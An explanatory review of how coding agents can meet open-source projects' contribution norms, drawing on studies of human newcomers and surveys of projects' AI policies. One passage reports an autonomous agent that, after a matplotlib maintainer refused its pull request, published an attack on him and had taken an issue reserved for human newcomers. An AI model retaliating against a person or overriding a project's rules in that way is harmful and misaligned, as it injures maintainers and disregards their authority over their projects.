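# How coding agents can follow the contribution norms of open-source projects: lessons from research on human newcomers

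## What does it mean for a coding agent to follow a project's norms?

Anyone may read, copy and change the source code of open-source software, and most open-source projects also accept improvements from outsiders. An outsider proposes a change, and a maintainer, who has authority over what goes into the project, accepts or refuses it. Some of these outsiders are now coding agents, which are language models that read files, edit code and run commands over many steps to finish a task. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) reports close to one million AI-authored proposals on the hosting site GitHub. Some projects have responded with special rules for AI contributions.

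A contribution norm is an expectation, written or unwritten, about how contributors choose, make, describe and discuss changes. Examples include a rule that every new feature needs a test and an understanding that contributors ask before rewriting a whole module. An agent follows a project's norms when it meets these expectations, including those that the person who set its task didn't mention.

### One bug fix, from issue to merge

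Suppose a small library converts a number of seconds into words. For 3,600 it should return "1 hour", but it returns "60 minutes" because the code uses "greater than" instead of "greater than or equal to". A user notices and opens an issue, a public entry in the project's tracker that reports a bug or requests a change.

A contributor who has never worked on the library reads the issue and decides to fix it. Outsiders cannot edit the project's files directly, so the contributor makes a personal copy of the repository (a fork) and works there on a branch, a separate line of work that does not change the main version. The fix adds one character. The contributor also writes a test, a few lines of code that call the function with 3,600 and check that it returns "1 hour".

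The contributor then submits a pull request, which is a proposed change with a description, for maintainers to review and merge. According to GitHub's *About pull requests*, its page shows the conversation, the commits (saved steps of the work, each with a short message), the results of automated checks, and the lines that differ from the existing code. A contributor who wants early reactions can open the pull request as a draft, which nobody can merge until its status changes. GitHub's *Proposing changes to your work with pull requests* explains that this process keeps only finished and approved work on the default branch.

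Opening the pull request triggers a server to run the library's existing tests and the new one, then report a pass or a failure. These automated tests catch any breakage they were written to check for, but they don't show whether the description makes sense or whether the project needed the change.

The maintainer makes those judgments. After reading the code, the maintainer asks the contributor to add a line to the changelog (the list of changes that users consult at each release) and suggests a clearer name for the test. The contributor makes both changes, and the maintainer approves the fix and merges it into the library.

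Merging a change also shifts work from the contributor to the maintainer. According to Robles and German (2026), in *You can contribute if you*, a maintainer has to judge whether a change is correct, useful, maintainable and worth carrying forward. Nicholas Tindle, a maintainer of the open-source agent project AutoGPT, says more bluntly in GitHub's *Your contributors are AI-first now. Is your project?* that whoever merges a stranger's generated code has to maintain it from then on.

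### Where the norms live

A norm is more than an instruction because it applies only to some changes. *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides each norm into four parts: the behaviour it governs, the files it covers, the condition that activates it, and any exception. The paper's example is "For new tests, use pytest" (pytest is a Python testing tool). The behaviour is using pytest, the files are the tests, and the condition is that the contributor is adding a new one. An agent that converted every old test to pytest would be misapplying the norm, which covers only new tests.

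The most obvious place to find a project's norms is its contribution guide, the written instructions to contributors, usually in a file named CONTRIBUTING.md. The guide for Jinja, a Python library that fills in text templates, is typical. It requires contributors who change code to also supply tests, update the relevant documentation and add a changelog entry. Projects also state norms in the pull request template, the text that appears in the description box of every new pull request. AutoGPT's template requires a test plan.

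Agent instruction files, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, are newer and load automatically when an agent starts work. They rarely contain all the rules an agent needs to follow. Yang and colleagues show that the maintainers of llama.cpp, a program for running language models, put their limits on AI contributions and the steps they reserve for humans in AGENTS.md, but put their rules on disclosing AI use and verifying the work in the contribution guide and the template. An agent that reads only the files that load automatically would miss those rules.

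Some norms take the form of automated checks. Contributors to AutoGPT's backend must reach 80 percent test coverage, which means the tests must run at least 80 percent of the code. GitHub reports that a pull request below the project's threshold cannot merge. An agent can hardly overlook such a norm, because a failed check blocks the merge until someone addresses it.

Norms that appear only in past reviews are much easier to miss. If a maintainer has told three earlier contributors to reuse an existing helper function instead of writing a new one, a fourth should reuse it too, even though no file contains the rule. *SWE-Gate* (2026) is a benchmark, or standard set of test tasks, for requirements that reviewers impose. Each task includes two repairs that both fix the bug, but only one meets the reviewers' requirement.

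Finally, some norms are habits that a contributor can only infer from the code. One example that He and colleagues examine comes from Tiktoken, a library that splits text into the units language models process. Certain malformed characters make its fast encoder fail, so the existing code catches the failure, repairs the text and tries again. A comment explains why. No rule requires new functions to do the same, but any that call this encoder need the same precaution.

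In many projects, someone who read the guide carefully would still miss some of the norms. *Do as I Do, Not as I Say* (2019) compared guidelines with practice in 53 active GitHub projects and found that the guidelines left out some of the agreed ways of contributing. They also gave more space to details that a tool could check than to how to contribute.

A contributor also can't assume that one project's norms apply to the next. Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, extracted 823 mandatory rules from the documentation of twelve Python projects and found a similar rule in another project for only 12 of those rules. Their measure compares wording, so it probably misses rules that agree in substance and understates the overlap. But some rules contradict each other in substance. Of two web frameworks, Django requires an issue number in the commit message and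 Flask forbids one.

### The agent, its harness and its operator

A language model on its own only produces text. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools, loads instruction files and runs its loop. *Harness Engineering* (2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness. Given the "60 minutes" bug, the model might produce a command to search for the function. The harness runs the command and returns the output as new text. The model then produces an edit, the harness applies it, and the loop continues through the tests until the work ends. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the documentation for one widely used harness, divides this loop into gathering context, taking action and verifying results.

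The harness matters for norms because it selects the text the model sees before each step, as *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) describes. An instruction file that the harness loads is in view from the start, whereas a contribution guide comes into view only if the agent opens it. The guide may not stay in view, because Claude Code compresses long sessions into a summary, and Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early on can get lost. An agent could therefore read the guide at the start and no longer have its rules when it writes the pull request description. Claude Code also supplies attribution lines for commits and pull requests by default, so a disclosure of AI use may come from the harness rather than the project's rules. More generally, *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) notes that a harness update can change an agent's behaviour while the model stays the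 same. A claim that a model "follows norms" therefore needs to specify the harness it ran in.

Every agent has an operator, the person or organisation that runs it and gives it its task. Operators vary a great deal in how closely they watch their agents, and this section distinguishes three arrangements.

In the closest arrangement, a person uses the agent as a tool. The person picks the issue, directs the work, reads the result and submits it under their own name. Claude Code's manual mode fits this arrangement because it requires approval before each file edit and shell command.

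Under light supervision, the operator gives a task to the agent, which works on it until it has opened a pull request. The operator checks in at the end or when a reviewer has a question. Changing one setting can be enough to move from close direction to light supervision. In Claude Code's auto mode, now the usual starting mode, a second program screens most actions and blocks the risky ones without asking anyone.

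An agent can also submit on its own, choosing both the projects and the changes. In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the Python plotting library matplotlib, refused a pull request from an agent called MJ Rathbun. The refusal was routine, but the agent then published an attack on him, as he recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. His follow-up post, *The Operator Came Forward*, includes the anonymous operator's account, which he could not verify. The operator reported telling the agent to find bugs in scientific projects, fix them and open pull requests, and having it schedule its own reminders to discover repositories and answer comments. By this account, the operator mostly sent the agent replies of five to ten words.

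A maintainer can seldom tell from outside which arrangement produced a pull request, and researchers have trouble too. *On Autopilot?* (2026) separates pull requests that developers delegated entirely to an agent from those that a human co-authored with one. Chung and Hassan (2026), in *Collaborator or Assistant?*, sorted 29,585 completed pull requests by who made the first commit and who merged. For three tools (Cursor, Devin and GitHub's Copilot agent), an agent made the first commit at least 96 percent of the time; for OpenAI's tools and Claude Code, a human did at least 95.6 percent of the time. Some of that contrast may arise because Chung and Hassan identify agents by account type and login name, so an agent that commits under its operator's login counts as a human.

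Their figures on merging are clearer. Automated accounts merged fewer than 0.1 percent of the pull requests from Cursor, Devin and Copilot. Most of the data is from mid-2025, and practice may have changed since, but at that time a person almost always decided whether to merge, even when an agent had handled the pull request from the first commit.

### Working code, compliant contributions, wanted contributions

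A contribution can contain working code and still be unacceptable to the project. Suppose an agent takes the issue about the library that prints "60 minutes". It replaces the faulty function with a call to a popular date-handling package and tidies the rest of the file. Every test passes, and the library now prints 3,600 seconds as "1 hour". But the contribution guide forbids new dependencies, which are outside packages that every user would have to install. The agent also hasn't added a changelog entry, and the maintainer has to review 400 changed lines when changing one character would have fixed the bug.

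A contribution can follow a project's norms and still be unwanted. If an agent submits a one-character change with a test, a changelog line and an accurate description, the maintainer may still close the pull request, perhaps because the next release removes the function.

Any pull request raises three separate questions: whether the code works, whether the contribution follows the project's norms, and whether the maintainers want it. Real patches can work and still break the project's norms. In a study by He and colleagues, the model Qwen 3.5 Flash wrote a patch for Jinja that passed all 171 functional checks. It also wrote tests and updated the documentation inside the code, but it left out the changelog entry, which the guide requires and the task description had not mentioned. Dang and colleagues show a patch for Django that passed the full test suite but used a form of true-or-false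 check that Django's documentation rules out. Neither lapse is serious, since a reviewer could correct either with a single comment.

The Tiktoken habit is harder to classify. An agent running DeepSeek V4 Flash added a new way of encoding text and passed all 18 checks, but left out the repair step for malformed characters. He et al. count this as a broken norm. It could also be called a bug that the checks missed, since malformed text would reach the encoder unrepaired. When a project's tests cover too little, its norms partly serve to keep the code working.

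Whether maintainers want a change depends on plans that aren't in the code. Tindle told GitHub that AutoGPT now almost never receives pull requests that don't work, but does receive ones that work and don't fit the roadmap. The database project SQLite accepts bug reports but no outside code, so it would reject even a patch with careful tests and commit messages. Mossdorf's *WTF* reports that MJ Rathbun picked up an issue matplotlib had published to ease new developers in, and that Shambaugh closed the pull request because the issue was for human contributors. Matplotlib also had a policy that a human who understands the change must stand behind any new code. The pull request was therefore both non-compliant and unwanted, whatever the merits of its code.

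Code also doesn't have to work before the other questions matter. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) uses "reviewability" to mean whether a pull request gives reviewers enough context, evidence and human engagement to make their effort worthwhile. An unfinished change can be welcome if its author explains what it is for and what is still uncertain, while a correct change can be hard to review because nobody explains it.

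### Why compare agents with human newcomers

A newcomer is someone with no accepted contribution to a given project, however skilled they are elsewhere. A programmer with twenty years of Python experience would still have to learn that Flask keeps issue numbers out of commit messages. In interviews for *Towards the First Code Contribution* (2024), one developer described the missing knowledge as "how to do the ceremonies they did, the process stuff". *When CONTRIBUTING Files Fall Short* (2026) notes that newcomers have to learn the social side of a project along with the technical side. They learn the social side mostly from the contribution guide, from watching others and from being corrected.

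A coding agent starts in much the same position as a human newcomer. It may write excellent code without knowing what the project's maintainers told the last contributor. For instance, each new Claude Code session starts without the history of earlier conversations, except for any notes the harness has saved.

Whether a pull request comes from an agent or a human newcomer, a maintainer also has to read it before knowing whether it was worth reading. Reading strangers' pull requests was a large part of maintainers' work even before agents. In a study by Pinto and colleagues that Rahman and colleagues cite, casual contributors made up 48.98 percent of the contributors to popular GitHub projects and wrote 1.73 percent of the commits. Rahman and colleagues describe review as an implicit social contract, in which contributors make their changes reviewable and reviewers give scarce attention in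 return. They also surveyed 239 practitioners about AI-authored pull requests. When a newcomer submitted one, respondents put more weight on how that person took part in the review than on the reputation in their profile.

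## How do human newcomers get accepted, and why do many fail?

Early research on newcomers examined how a stranger becomes one of a project's trusted developers. In the early 2000s, open-source projects ran on mailing lists. A newcomer who wanted to change the code emailed a patch, often only a few lines long, and someone with commit rights (permission to change the code directly) decided whether to apply it. A few newcomers eventually gained commit rights themselves. Later studies, which use data from GitHub and similar sites, examine an easier step, the first accepted contribution, and count the people who never reach it.

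### The joining script on Freenet

*Community, joining, and specialization in open source software innovation* (von Krogh, Spaeth and Lakhani, 2003) examines Freenet, a program for sharing files anonymously without a central server. Thirty developers gained commit rights on the project during the period studied. Drawing mainly on the project's mailing list, the study looks for what separated them from the other people who posted there.

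Von Krogh and colleagues use the term "joining script" for a recognised way of turning up, taking part in the conversation and then asking to join. People who departed from the script seemed less likely to get commit rights. Ducheneaut (2005) built on these findings from the Freenet project in *Socialization in an Open Source Software Community*. He reported that successful joiners first read the mailing list for a long time, often several months, without posting. They then started humbly, by offering solutions to problems the project already had. When they reported a fault, they usually included code to fix it.

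Other newcomers instead presented their credentials and asked for work. One Freenet interviewee described the typical case as an engineer with five years of Java experience who would really like to help and wants something to do, and said that "this person tends not to do anything."

Some newcomers also gave the project a large feature, known as a feature gift. These gifts tended to draw on knowledge the newcomer already had. For example, someone who had written encryption code elsewhere might offer an encryption module. Such gifts suit a project made of separate modules, because the newcomer can specialise in one part without understanding the rest.

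Offering a large gift seems to contradict the advice to start humbly. We can't determine from the Freenet study when a gift is welcome, because its propositions are based on one project's history. The Python case is a better guide to the timing.

### Six stages on Python

Ducheneaut followed Python's developer mailing list and source code through 2002. He wrote a program that mapped the project month by month, showing who answered whom and who changed which part of the code. He then read every message from the people whose paths stood out.

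Very few people went from posting on the mailing list to contributing code in 2002. Of the 284 people who took part that year, 136 posted a single message and never returned. Of the other 148, only 28 changed any code, and four of those made more than half of the year's 7,075 commits. Four people who had made no commits in the previous two years started in 2002, after posting to the list for one to six months. Another 56 people joined the discussions that year without ever contributing code. The 284 include established developers and people who may only have wanted an answer to a question, so four in 284 is not a success rate for newcomers.

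The successful ones went through roughly the same stages:

1. They watched the development discussions.
2. They reported bugs and proposed a patch with each report.
3. They gained commit rights and fixed bugs directly.
4. They took charge of a project the size of a module.
5. They developed it, gathered support for it and defended it in public.
6. The core members approved it and made it part of Python.

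One example is a developer whom Ducheneaut calls Fred, who used Python in his job. In his first message, in January 2002, Fred asked why a new version had broken his application. He then reported bugs with patches attached, and was soon fixing bugs himself. In February he proposed adding his own module to Python's standard library. Guido van Rossum, Python's founder, had no immediate objection but said that similar packages existed and that Fred would have to explain why his was better. Fred then ran a separate mailing list to compare the options, while continuing to repair the parts of Python that his module relied on. In November 2003, 21 months after the proposal, van Rossum moved to adopt the module.

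David tried the same thing faster. His first message, in March 2002, was a bug report without a fix. A week later he asked the developers to consider a module he had written. The core members dismissed it with contempt, and David left after a couple more bug reports. Jeff answered beginners' questions and discussed the language's design with real expertise. He became a good source of advice, but he never proposed any code and did not become a developer.

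Ducheneaut explains these outcomes by identity, meaning what other members know about a person from their public work, and by the recruiting of allies. Fred had an identity as a reliable bug fixer when he made his large proposal, and David had none. Fred also had allies. When he announced that he would close a bug unless anyone complained, he had already discussed related matters with van Rossum and other senior developers, so an objector would have had to disagree with them too. Ducheneaut reads this as politics. A plainer reading is that the earlier discussions had improved Fred's solution. The messages fit both readings, and either way, it makes sense to find out what the relevant people think before proposing a change.

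Nobody coached Fred. Python's documentation warned newcomers that they would have to learn whom to ask and how to convince developers that a patch was useful. The website described the early steps, such as finding bugs and suggesting fixes, but the norms for the later stages were mostly unwritten. Fred was an experienced programmer with a professional reason to persist, so we can't attribute his success to his approach alone.

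### Who stays

In *Who Will Stay in the FLOSS Community?*, Zhou and Mockus (2015) modelled a newcomer's odds of becoming a long-term contributor. They used issue tracker records from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and Gnome, a desktop environment for Linux. The model was based on how involved the person was at the start and what environment they met in the project. Two early events were important in the model: whether the newcomer began with an existing issue or opened a new one, and what happened to the issues they reported.

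*Who Will Become a Long-Term Contributor?* applied a similar model to the web framework Rails. It reports that future long-term contributors were more active in their first month than other joiners and had a more community-oriented attitude.

These results are harder to turn into advice than the Freenet and Python ones. Activity in the first month may only show that someone has time, or an employer who uses the software. An agent could easily be very active for a month without having the commitment that such activity indicated in people. Staying is also different from being accepted. *A Large Scale Study of Long-Time Contributor Prediction for GitHub Projects*, which covers 75,046 contributors to 917 projects, defines long-time contributors by the interval between their first and last commits, so someone who made a single excellent pull request would not count.

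### Barriers before the first contribution

Igor Steinmacher and colleagues approached the subject from the other end and catalogued what stops people. Their 2015 review of earlier research found 15 barriers, which they sorted into five groups, and a later model expanded the list to 58. Santos, Felizardo and colleagues (2024), in *Software Solutions for Newcomers' Onboarding in Software Projects*, give the groups as social interaction, previous knowledge, finding a way to start, documentation and technical hurdles. Some typical cases are:

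- Social interaction: a newcomer asks a question and gets a late reply, an unfriendly one or none.
- Previous knowledge: a newcomer understands the bug but has never used the project's programming language or git, the tool that records changes to the code.
- Finding a way to start: a newcomer wants to help but can't tell which of several hundred open issues is manageable.
- Documentation: the project has no guide for contributors, or the guide describes a procedure the maintainers have dropped.
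- Technical hurdles: a newcomer can't get the software to build, or can write the fix but not a test for it.

The classification shows the range of barriers but doesn't rank them, so a barrier that one person mentioned in an interview gets the same weight as one that stops hundreds. Santos and colleagues reviewed 32 studies of software meant to help newcomers, such as systems that recommend tasks or mentors, and concluded that many of the barriers remain unaddressed. They also found that researchers mostly evaluated these tools in laboratory experiments, so the tools' effect in working projects is uncertain.

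### People whose pull requests nobody accepted

*Almost There* (Steinmacher, Pinto and colleagues, 2018) provides the most direct evidence about failure. It examines "quasi-contributors", people who submitted pull requests to a project but never had one accepted there. The data covers 21 well-known GitHub projects, including Django, Rails and Kubernetes, from July 2011 to February 2017.

The study found 10,099 quasi-contributors, people who had submitted pull requests but never had one accepted. The same projects had 14,623 contributors with accepted work, so quasi-contributors made up about four in ten of the total. They had made 12,367 unsuccessful pull requests, and about 85 percent of them had tried only once. Five projects had more quasi-contributors than contributors. Bootstrap, a toolkit for building websites, had 1,962 quasi-contributors and 844 contributors.

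Steinmacher and colleagues then emailed 5,138 of these people to ask why maintainers hadn't merged their work, and 335 (6.5 percent) replied. The table shows ten of the reasons, how many respondents gave each one, and how many of those disagreed with the refusal. The last column sorts the reasons by the three questions that any pull request raises.

| Reason the contributor gave | Mentions | Disagreed with refusal | Question |
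|---|---|---|---|
| Another change replaced or duplicated it | 52 | 7 | Wanted? |
| Contributor and team had different views | 45 | 27 | Wanted? |
| Change not needed or not relevant | 37 | 8 | Wanted? |
| Maintainers showed no interest | 25 | 18 | Unclear |
| Not the best solution | 24 | 2 | Works? |
| Contributor lacked experience or commitment | 20 | 4 | Unclear |
| Change had side effects | 12 | 2 | Works? |
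| No tests | 11 | 2 | Norms? |
| Guidelines not followed | 6 | 0 | Norms? |
| Bureaucracy | 6 | 5 | Norms? |

The full list has 19 categories. Respondents gave 276 reasons, not counting blank answers and "don't know". By a rough sorting, 151 concern whether the project wanted the change, 46 concern the quality of the solution and 29 concern norms. So many of these contributors would have failed even if they had written better code and followed every rule, because someone else had fixed the problem or the maintainers didn't see a problem.

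Contributors mostly accepted a refusal when they could see a reason for it. Few objected when their work duplicated another change, and none did when a larger change was already under way. Contributors objected when the decision was a matter of opinion or when nobody paid attention to their work. Thirteen people had received no answer or review. Another thirteen said that maintainers had turned down their pull request and then implemented the idea themselves, and ten of these contributors disagreed with the refusal.

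People who disagreed with the refusal were also more likely to say it had discouraged them. Of the 105 who disagreed and answered the question about motivation, 62 said the refusal had put them off or stopped them from submitting more, compared with 37 of the 215 who agreed with it.

Twenty-one maintainers answered a separate survey. Ten named unneeded changes as a common reason for refusal, which fits the contributors' answers. But nine named failure to follow guidelines, a reason that only six of the 335 contributors gave. One maintainer counted coding style, missing tests and messy version history as guideline problems. Even if the eleven contributors who mentioned missing tests are included, a much larger share of maintainers than contributors named guideline problems.

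Many newcomers may have broken rules they didn't know about, and maintainers may not always have pointed them out. The two surveys also asked different things. Contributors explained what happened to their own pull requests, while maintainers described what was common across their project and may have remembered the irritating cases best. Steinmacher and colleagues checked both accounts by reading a sample of 263 refused pull requests. The three most common reasons for refusal were duplication (32), the contributor's lack of experience or commitment (25) and changes the project didn't need (22), rather than broken guidelines.

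Contributors and maintainers disagreed most about the maintainers' role in failed contributions. Twenty-five contributors blamed a lack of interest from maintainers. No maintainer did, although one said that people love to contribute code but rarely want to review it. Seven maintainers instead cited contributors' inexperience, and one suspected that newcomers submit duplicates because they don't look for existing patches.

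The study counted some people as failures who had succeeded. Among the respondents, 44 (13.1 percent) said they had been misidentified, in some cases because a maintainer had added their work to the project by another route, which left the pull request marked as unmerged. Steinmacher and colleagues removed these cases from their analysis of the answers, but the total of 10,099 is probably somewhat too high.

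### Does following the standard advice help?

Guides for newcomers repeat much the same advice, most of which comes from interviews and surveys. In *From First Patch to Long-Term Contributor*, Turzo, Sultana and Bosu (2024) tested this advice against records of what maintainers accepted. They selected 16 studies from a literature search and drew out 15 recommendations, such as starting with a bug fix or responding quickly to reviewers. For each recommendation, they defined a measure that a program could compute. The measure for responding quickly was based on the time between a review and the contributor's next version.

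Turzo and colleagues used eight datasets. Five are large projects that review code with the tool Gerrit: Android, LibreOffice, oVirt, Typo3 and Wikimedia. The other three are groups of 385 GitHub projects each, with low, medium and high activity. Together they contain about 1.4 million code reviews and 6 million pull requests. For each dataset, the researchers fitted one statistical model for newcomers and another for people who already had an accepted change. Each model estimates how the odds of acceptance vary with one behaviour when the other measured behaviours stay the same.

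No recommendation held for newcomers in all eight datasets. Only the advice to keep revising after review held in all eight for experienced contributors. The table shows how many datasets supported each recommendation and how many contradicted it. The remaining datasets showed no clear association in the model.

| Advice | Newcomers: for / against | Experienced contributors: for / against |
|---|---|---|
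| Fix a bug | 7 / 0 | 7 / 0 |
| Add fewer lines | 7 / 0 | 7 / 0 |
| Keep revising after review | 6 / 1 | 8 / 0 |
| Work on documentation | 5 / 0 | 2 / 3 |
| Choose a less complex change | 4 / 0 | 0 / 4 |
| Respond quickly | 4 / 2 | 7 / 0 |
| Delete fewer lines | 3 / 2 | 0 / 5 |
| Add new functionality | 1 / 2 | 1 / 3 |

Newcomers' bug fixes and small additions are accepted most often. The strongest single result is that, in the most active GitHub projects, newcomers who worked on a "good first issue", which maintainers label as suitable for beginners, had 5.57 times the odds of acceptance. Because this is a ratio of odds, not probabilities, it would raise an acceptance rate of 50 percent to about 85 percent.

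Several kinds of advice that helped newcomers had the opposite effect for experienced contributors. On GitHub, making a change more complex lowered a newcomer's odds of acceptance but raised the odds for someone whose work had been accepted before. Maintainers may be more willing to trust a complex change from someone they know, or experienced contributors may be better at choosing and writing one. In either case, an outsider who copies a project's regular developers may be copying the wrong behaviour.

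Turzo and colleagues compare newcomers with other newcomers and find that adding more lines lowers the odds of acceptance. In *Almost There*, refused pull requests were smaller than merged ones, with a median of 3 added lines against 7.5. But the merged group includes work by established contributors, so the difference is weak evidence that small changes hurt newcomers' chances.

Longer titles and descriptions had almost no effect. More readable ones didn't help either, but the study measured readability with the Flesch formula, which scores text by the length of its words and sentences. A fluent description of the wrong problem would score well, so the result doesn't show that maintainers are indifferent to a clear explanation of what a change does and why.

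The advice to keep revising has a different problem. The study counts how many versions a contributor submitted, but a change that maintainers refuse immediately never gets a second version, so the count partly reflects the maintainers' interest. The exception was the most active GitHub projects, where extra rounds of revision slightly lowered a newcomer's odds of acceptance. Turzo and colleagues suggest that busy maintainers accept a change if it is right within a few rounds and otherwise refuse it.

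The models also leave most of the outcome unexplained. The newcomer models for GitHub score between 0.09 and 0.13, where 1 would be a perfect fit. None of the 15 recommendations measures whether the project wanted the change, and the quasi-contributors' answers suggest that unwanted changes are the most common difficulty.

### What these studies can't see

All of this research observes people or asks them questions. None of it randomly assigned newcomers to attach patches to their bug reports. Newcomers who attach patches may also be better programmers or more motivated, so copying the habit might bring less success than the comparisons suggest.

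The projects studied are mostly large or well known. Even the low-activity projects in Turzo and colleagues' sample had at least 20 contributors and 20 pull requests in three months. A library with one part-time maintainer may work quite differently.

The studies also miss people who leave no record, such as someone who reads a contribution guide, fails to build the software and gives up without posting to a mailing list or opening a pull request. Interviews can recover some of these experiences, but mainly from people researchers can find. As a result, there is better evidence on how maintainers treat contributions than on how many people never manage to make one.

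### Behaviours an agent could copy

A few behaviours recur in studies with different methods, and an agent with access to a project's files and public discussions could in principle perform all of them:

1. Look for existing work first. Before writing code, search open and closed issues, pull requests and recent commits for the same problem. Duplication was the most common reason for refusal in both the contributors' answers and the sample of refused pull requests.
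2. Start from a problem the project already recognises, and supply the fix along with the report. Successful newcomers did this on Freenet and Python, and bug fixes improved newcomers' odds in seven of Turzo and colleagues' eight datasets.
3. Ask before building anything large. The question should say what the change is for and why it is better than the alternatives, as van Rossum required of Fred. Differences of opinion about what a project needed were the second most common reason that contributors gave.
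4. Find out who has worked on the affected code and what they decided. Fred did this by asking questions on the list. An agent can start with the commit history and old discussions, and mention the relevant decision in its proposal.
5. Add as few lines as the fix requires. However, a tiny change isn't automatically welcome. Two maintainers in the quasi-contributor study regarded corrections of style or typos as noise, and one project refused a pull request that added a single comma.
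6. Include everything the project demands before submitting, such as tests and signed agreements. Bootstrap closed pull requests that came without tests, and few of the newcomers who met that response came back with a second attempt.
7. Check the change against the current version of the project. A contributor to Angular, another web framework, corrected a tutorial that maintainers had updated a few days earlier, so the correction was already wrong.
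8. Stay until the review ends. Some quasi-contributors disappeared after submitting, and maintainers couldn't accept even solid code when nobody made the changes they asked for.

An agent could follow most of this list within a single pull request. Building an identity takes longer, because other members have to remember a contributor's earlier work. Fred's bug fixes helped his later proposal because the people judging it knew he had made them. To build a similar identity, an agent would need to keep a recognisable account and a record of its past contributions.

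## What rules have projects set for AI contributions?

An agent that copied all of these behaviours could still be unwelcome, because some projects refuse AI contributions outright and many more accept them only on conditions that earlier newcomers never faced. Most of the written rules are less than a year old. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, tracked 92 files containing only a project's AI policy. Projects created 8 of these files in 2025 and 84 in 2026, and have already revised about half of them.

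### How many projects ban AI?

Hora and colleagues classified 281 AI policies and found that 234 permit or encourage AI in code contributions, while 42 forbid it. They searched the 2,000 active GitHub repositories with the most stars (users' bookmarks, a rough measure of popularity) and found policies in 245, about one in eight. They added 36 from well-known projects and organisations such as the Linux kernel. The three researchers divided the policies among themselves and classified them by hand. As a check, two of them separately classified the same 30 policies and agreed on 90 percent of the labels.

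Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *To Ban or not to Ban?*, studied projects' AI policies as of February 2026. They screened the 800 most-starred repositories, found 37 with explicit AI rules, and followed links from those to 30 more. Two coders independently sorted the 67 cases by their main reasoning. Forty accept AI under special conditions, 14 prohibit it, and 13 apply their ordinary quality standards whatever tool the contributor used.

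Robles and German combined 118 policies from an earlier version of Hora and colleagues' data with a list of 106 projects that volunteers maintain. After removing duplicates, they had 209 projects. Claude Code filled in a form for each one, and the researchers checked every entry by hand. They found that 42 prohibit AI.

*Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* (Chiang, 2026) gives a fourth count, from the tracking site Open Source Says No. The site listed 221 projects on 20 November 2026, and 24 of them banned AI-generated contributions.

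| Source | Policies | How it found them | Share that ban AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Source Says No | 221 | Popular projects and major infrastructure | 11% |
| Hora and colleagues | 281 | Most-starred repositories, plus 36 others | 15% |
| Robles and German | 209 | Most-starred repositories and a volunteer list | 20% |
| Yang and colleagues | 67 | Most-starred repositories, then links between policies | 21% |

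Much of the variation in these figures comes from how the projects were chosen. Robles and German found that 36 percent of the projects on the list compiled by volunteers prohibited AI, while 69 percent of those from the most-starred repositories allowed it. The volunteers collected policies because of the debate over AI, so they picked up projects with strong views.

The figures also depend on what each study counted. Hora and colleagues' 15 percent covers bans on AI in code, but only 15 of their 281 policies (5 percent) forbid AI for every kind of contribution. Yang and colleagues classified each project by its dominant reasoning, and 43 percent of the projects they counted as conditional also exclude some kinds of AI input, such as fully generated pull requests.

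For popular projects, Hora and colleagues' figure is probably the best guide, because most of their sample came from a defined list rather than from policies somebody had already noticed. But the figure describes only projects with a policy. The search found no policy in most of the 2,000 repositories, and an agent can't assume that those projects allow AI contributions.

### Four kinds of rule

The strictest rule is that AI users should not contribute. The programming language Zig has a "Strict No LLM / No AI Policy" that covers prose as well as code. Other projects accept code that a person wrote with AI but refuse contributions from agents working alone. The maintainers of Requests, a Python library for fetching web pages, write "Absolutely no unsupervised agentic tools like OpenClaw", referring to a popular autonomous agent. The maintainers of llama.cpp tell such agents to stop and remove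 the project from their lists.

Hora and colleagues found explicit bans on autonomous agents in only 26 policies. That count probably understates the opposition, because they recorded these bans only as measures against "AI slop" (low-quality AI content produced in bulk). They also found 189 policies, some of which are among the 26, that require a person to review, understand or test the work, a requirement that an agent acting alone can't meet.

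Some bans cover a single type of task. LLVM (a set of tools for building compilers) and Firefox reserve their "good first issues" for people who are learning. An agent that copied successful human newcomers by choosing one of these issues would break the project's rules.

137 of the 281 policies also require contributors to disclose AI use. The Deno project, which makes a program for running JavaScript, tells contributors who use AI that "you must disclose this in your PR description" and rejects pull requests when it suspects undisclosed AI use. The maintainers of Spec Kit, a GitHub project, say that disclosure helps them decide how much scrutiny a change needs.

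Projects differ in how much AI use contributors must report. Actual, a budgeting program, asks contributors to report AI use only if it accounts for a "significant portion" of the work. The game engine Godot presumes that changes under 15 lines are trivial. PicoClaw, which its developers built largely with AI, requires every contributor to choose one of three levels of AI use, from fully AI-generated to mostly human-written.

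A third group of rules requires contributors to verify their work before submitting it. Kornia, a computer vision library, requires every functional change to include "a pasted snippet of the local test logs" and a reference to an existing library that confirms the method. PostHog, which makes software for analysing product use, tells contributors to "Understand your code, test it, and be ready to explain". A rule like PostHog's applies to the operator as well as the agent, because an agent can run tests and paste the output by itself but can't understand the code on its operator's behalf.

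Finally, many projects reserve a specific step for humans, most often conversation. Seventy-eight policies forbid AI in comments, discussions or reviews, though many of these projects welcome AI-assisted code. The database project DuckDB states that "Comments are expected to be written by humans". The reference manager JabRef tells agents in its AGENTS.md file to "Never commit generated code without human review" and forbids them to automate the submission of changes.

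Signing off a commit is another step reserved for humans. Some projects ask contributors to sign off to certify, under the Developer Certificate of Origin, that they have the right to submit the code. Scientific Python, a community that publishes development guidance for research software, advises that an AI must never add this signature, because only a human can make the legal certification.

Bans and reserved steps are restraint rules, which require an agent to stop, withdraw or leave a step to a human. Disclosure and verification rules instead require the agent to add something to the pull request. Researchers have begun to test whether agents obey these rules.

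### Why maintainers restrict AI

Robles and German recorded the reasons that 42 projects gave for prohibiting AI contributions and that 34 projects gave for setting conditions on them. A dash means they reported no count for that reason.

| Reason | Prohibit (42) | Accept with conditions (34) |
|---|---|---|
| Review burden | 34 | 30 |
| Code quality | 33 | 34 |
| Copyright and licensing | 24 | 9 |
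| Certifying authorship | 15 | – |
| Trust and contact between people | 15 | 14 |
| Newcomers' learning | 14 | 12 |
| Ethics and environment | 8 | – |
| Security | 3 | – |
| Contributor must understand the change | – | 34 |

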